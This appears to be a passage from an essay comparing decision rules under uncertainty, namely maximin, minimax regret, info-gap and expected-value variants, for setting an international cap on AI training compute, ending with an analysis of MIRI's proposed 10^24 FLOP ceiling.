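The rules also give similar ceilings when the range of possible danger points is narrow. If danger could begin only between 24 and 25, minimax regret would give 24.2 at a ratio of 5, close to maximin's 24. MIRI mentions people who worry mainly about job loss, which even a small advance on current AI could make much worse. They know roughly where the harm they fear begins, so they have little need for a special decision rule.

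### Two governments with one rule

Two governments can both use minimax regret and still choose different caps. The rule sets the cap at the lowest plausible onset plus the width of the range of plausible onsets divided by the harm ratio, and the governments may estimate these values differently.

- Government A thinks danger could begin anywhere from 24 to 29 and uses a ratio of 5. Its cap is 24 + 5 ÷ 5 = 25.
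- Government B thinks danger could begin anywhere from 26 to 30 and uses a ratio of 2. Its cap is 26 + 4 ÷ 2 = 28.

B would allow a thousand times as much compute as A. If B accepted A's harm ratio, its cap would fall to 26.8. If it also accepted that danger could begin at 24, its cap would fall to 25.2. The remaining difference of 0.2 comes from the top of the range, so the two governments could discuss that last.

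Governments can also agree on a cap while using different rules. A government that used maximin and thought danger could begin no lower than 25 would choose a cap of 25, the same as A. So would one that used info-gap and required a benefit of 1. All three could sign a treaty at that cap, but new evidence might divide them. If research ruled out an onset below 25, A would want to raise the cap to 25.8, while the other two would keep it at 25.

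### Conditions that no rule can meet together

One way to choose between rules is to list the conditions a sensible rule should meet and check which rules meet them. The mathematician John Milnor did this with the standard rules for choices made in complete ignorance of the probabilities, in *Games Against Nature* (1951), a RAND memorandum that became a book chapter in 1954. No rule can meet all his conditions at once. *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature* (Gustafsson, 2022) and TU Delft's lecture slides *Games Against Nature* (2010) explain where the standard rules fail. The table adds the lowest-expected-value rule, with 10 per cent free weight around equal probabilities. The Hurwicz rule scores each option by a weighted average of its best and worst outcomes.

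| Condition | Rules that break it |
|---|---|
| Adding an option should not change the ranking of the others | Minimax regret |
| Adding the same amount to every option's payoff in one state should not change the choice | Maximin, Hurwicz, lowest expected value |
| Splitting one state into two identical ones should not change the ranking | Expected value with equal probabilities, lowest expected value |
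| An option that is never worse than another and sometimes better should rank above it | Maximin, Hurwicz, minimax regret |

Ruling out caps above 27 lowers the minimax regret cap from 25 to 24.6, which violates the condition about adding options. Adding an unavoidable loss of 30 in the world where danger begins at 29 raises the maximin cap from 24 to 29, which violates the condition about equal changes. The same loss raises the lowest-expected-value cap only from 24.56 to 25.11, because 90 per cent of the probability stays with the uniform distribution.

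The whole-number payoff table shows the problem with splitting. If all six onsets are equally likely, a cap of 25 has the highest average payoff, about 0.17. But an analyst might list an onset of 24 twice, once for danger from biological weapons and once for danger from cyberattacks, and treat all seven entries as equally likely. The average payoff for a cap of 25 then falls to about −0.43, and 24 becomes the best cap, although there is no new evidence. Splitting can also change the ranking under the lowest-expected-value rule, which keeps most of its weight on equal probabilities. Maximin and minimax regret still give the same caps.

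Maximin fails the last condition in the step variant when the fixed loss is 4. A cap of 28 never has a lower payoff than a cap of 24 and gains 4 if danger begins at 28 or above, but maximin ranks them equally because both have a worst payoff of 0. Leximin breaks such ties by comparing the second-worst outcomes, but Gustafsson notes that it is sensitive to splitting.

He proves that a conflict of this kind is unavoidable. His example, adapted here to the danger onset, has three policies with these payoffs:

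| Policy | Danger begins early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 |

If "middle" and "late" were one state, A's payoffs would be 2 in the early state and 1 in the combined state, and B's would be 1 and 2. Someone with no idea which state is more likely should be indifferent between A and B, and splitting a state should not change that. B and C differ only in that their early and late payoffs are swapped, so she should be indifferent between them too. If adding an option never changes the ranking of the others, both judgements still hold when all three policies are available, so A and C are equally good. But C is never worse than A and is better in the middle state, so she should prefer C.

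Gustafsson uses this result to defend equal probabilities. Critics reject them because splitting a state can change the answer, but he argues that every plausible rule has this problem. His defence leaves open how to divide the possibilities into states. He considers treating two states as different whenever some possible option would have different outcomes in them, but he expects this to produce an enormous number of states. For a compute cap, every point in the range would become a separate state, and the parties would still have to choose whether to space those points by powers of ten or by FLOP.

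Replacing the last condition with a weaker one avoids the contradiction. However, *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) presents a theorem by Hurwicz showing that any rule meeting the weaker conditions must judge options only by their best and worst outcomes. In the whole-number table, a cap of 25 has a payoff of −4 if danger begins at 24 and 1 at the other five onsets. Such a rule would rank it equal to a policy with a payoff of −4 at five onsets and 1 at only one. A reader of the post concluded that people who refuse to assign probabilities have no principled way to weigh the cases in the middle. This is a good reason to consider sets of distributions, which give those cases some influence, although a set built around equal probabilities is still sensitive to splitting.

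Every rule violates at least one condition, so the parties must decide which failure would do the least damage in their negotiations. The TU Delft slides favor equal probabilities because their author considers the condition about adding options particularly important in his field and the one about splitting not important at all. For a compute cap, the opposite view is more convincing, because spacing equal probabilities by FLOP instead of powers of ten raised the cap two thousandfold, and no evidence settles which spacing is right. Minimax regret's failure is easier to handle, since negotiators can measure regret against the whole plausible range.

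### What water planners found

Water planners have compared rules like these on real systems. In *How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?* (2015), Herman and colleagues studied water supply in North Carolina's Research Triangle. They varied how analysts generate options, choose scenarios, measure robustness and identify the important uncertainties, and found that these choices led to "substantially different planning alternatives". They recommended searching for options instead of fixing a list in advance, and judging robustness by several performance requirements that the people affected help set.

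McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Metrics*, explain why the measures can rank options differently. Calculating each measure takes three steps. The analyst expresses performance as raw payoffs, regrets or pass-or-fail results, selects some or all of the scenarios, and combines the results into one score. Maximin and minimax regret, for example, differ only in the first step. Two measures are likely to rank a pair of options the same way if the measures are similar at each step, or if one option is better in nearly all scenarios. If one option is better in every scenario, all the measures they consider give the same ranking.

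One compute cap is rarely better than another in every scenario, so different measures can easily rank them differently. In the base case, the lower of any two caps in the plausible range is better if danger begins early and worse if it begins late.

McPhail and colleagues suggest matching the measure to the problem. A city that must not run out of water has a firm requirement, so its planners could count the scenarios in which supply meets demand. If they also worry about building expensive reservoirs that nobody needs, regret is more suitable. The worse the consequences of failure, the more weight they should give to extreme scenarios. A compute cap raises all of these concerns, so the advice does not identify a single best measure.

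They also give both maximin and minimax regret the highest rating for risk aversion, because each depends on a single worst scenario, though they call these ratings subjective. The shared rating would mislead someone choosing a cap. At a harm ratio of 2, minimax regret allows 300 times as much compute as maximin, because it counts a cap that is too low as a possible worst case.

### Which rule a treaty body could defend

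A treaty body would have to explain its cap to governments that distrust each other and to companies that stand to lose money. Anderson and Zachary say public planners like minimax regret partly because it is a clear procedure that needs no probabilities, which helps them avoid appearing to favor anyone. The TU Delft slides recommend minimax regret for elected officials who may have to justify a decision afterwards, and maximin for people in charge of health, security or safety.

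To choose a ceiling by expected value, the body would have to publish a probability distribution for the danger onset. Manski warns against "incredible certitude", meaning precise claims that rest on weak evidence. He also describes "dueling certitudes", in which experts start from different assumptions and make contradictory predictions. If the body published one distribution, its opponents could publish another with about as much support. Manski argues that conclusions from weak assumptions can win wider agreement, and that scientists who want the public's trust should admit what they do not know. A range of onsets fits this advice better than a single distribution, although the parties may also disagree about the range.

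Maximin is the easiest rule to explain, since the body only has to say that its limit is safe even if danger begins at the lowest level it considers plausible. But the body would struggle to tell people what the world was giving up, because that isn't part of the calculation. Info-gap is also simple to explain, but the public would reasonably ask why the severity of the harm made no difference. The lowest-expected-value rule is harder to defend, because the body would have to justify leaving 10 per cent of the probability free rather than 5 or 20.

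With minimax regret, the body could publish the lowest onset, the highest onset and the harm ratio, and anyone could check the ceiling with a line of arithmetic. In the base case, it could say that a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP would never be more than 4 units worse than the ideal ceiling, and that every other ceiling could be. This explanation accounts for the harm of setting the ceiling too high and the benefits lost by setting it too low, so minimax regret is probably the best choice when the harm is serious but people could reasonably trade it against benefits.

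The minimax regret explanation would be much less persuasive after a catastrophe. If danger had begun at 10^24 FLOP, few people would accept limiting the largest regret as a reason for having allowed ten times as much compute. But a body concerned mainly with extinction would use a far higher harm ratio, at which the two rules give nearly the same ceiling. It could therefore use the simpler maximin explanation and concentrate on defending its choice of the lowest onset.

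### Reading the proposed cap of 10^24

MIRI chose its ceiling of 10^24 FLOP by weighing several considerations rather than applying a formal decision rule. It called the result "somewhat conservative" and said it was not tied to the exact numbers. The illustrative model can still show what someone would have to believe to reach the same ceiling under each rule.

| Rule | Inputs that give a cap of 10^24 FLOP |
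|---|---|
| Maximin | A lowest onset of 10^24, with any harm ratio above 1 |
| Lowest expected value, 10% free weight | A range of 24 to 29, with a harm ratio of 10 or more |
| Minimax regret, or expected value with a uniform distribution | A highest onset of 10^29, and a lowest onset of 10^19 at a ratio of 2, about 6 × 10^22 at a ratio of 5, or about 8 × 10^23 at a ratio of 50 |
| Info-gap | No required benefit beyond what 10^24 FLOP allows |

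The number 24 appears often in this section's first table because the model's range starts at 24. If the range started at 23, maximin would give 23 at every ratio, so the repeated 24s are not evidence for MIRI's number.

A better test is whether MIRI's own premises lead to a lowest onset of danger near 10^24 FLOP. MIRI does not consider today's frontier models dangerous in the relevant sense, so suppose that danger could begin as low as 10^25 FLOP with today's methods. If, as in MIRI's figures, an agreement took two years to come into force and the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, the lowest onset would be 10^25 ÷ 9, or about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, when the agreement took effect. If restrictions on research then stopped further progress, maximin would give almost exactly MIRI's ceiling.

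MIRI does not present this calculation. It also counts the benefits lost through a low limit, so minimax regret with a high harm ratio fits its reasoning better than maximin does. This rule would give a slightly higher cap than maximin from the same lowest onset.

The match with 10^24 also depends heavily on the inputs. If the agreement took only one year, the lowest onset would be about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. MIRI says newer data suggest progress faster than threefold a year. At sixfold a year for two years, the lowest onset would be about 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP, and a cap of 10^24 would be more than three times too high for someone using maximin.
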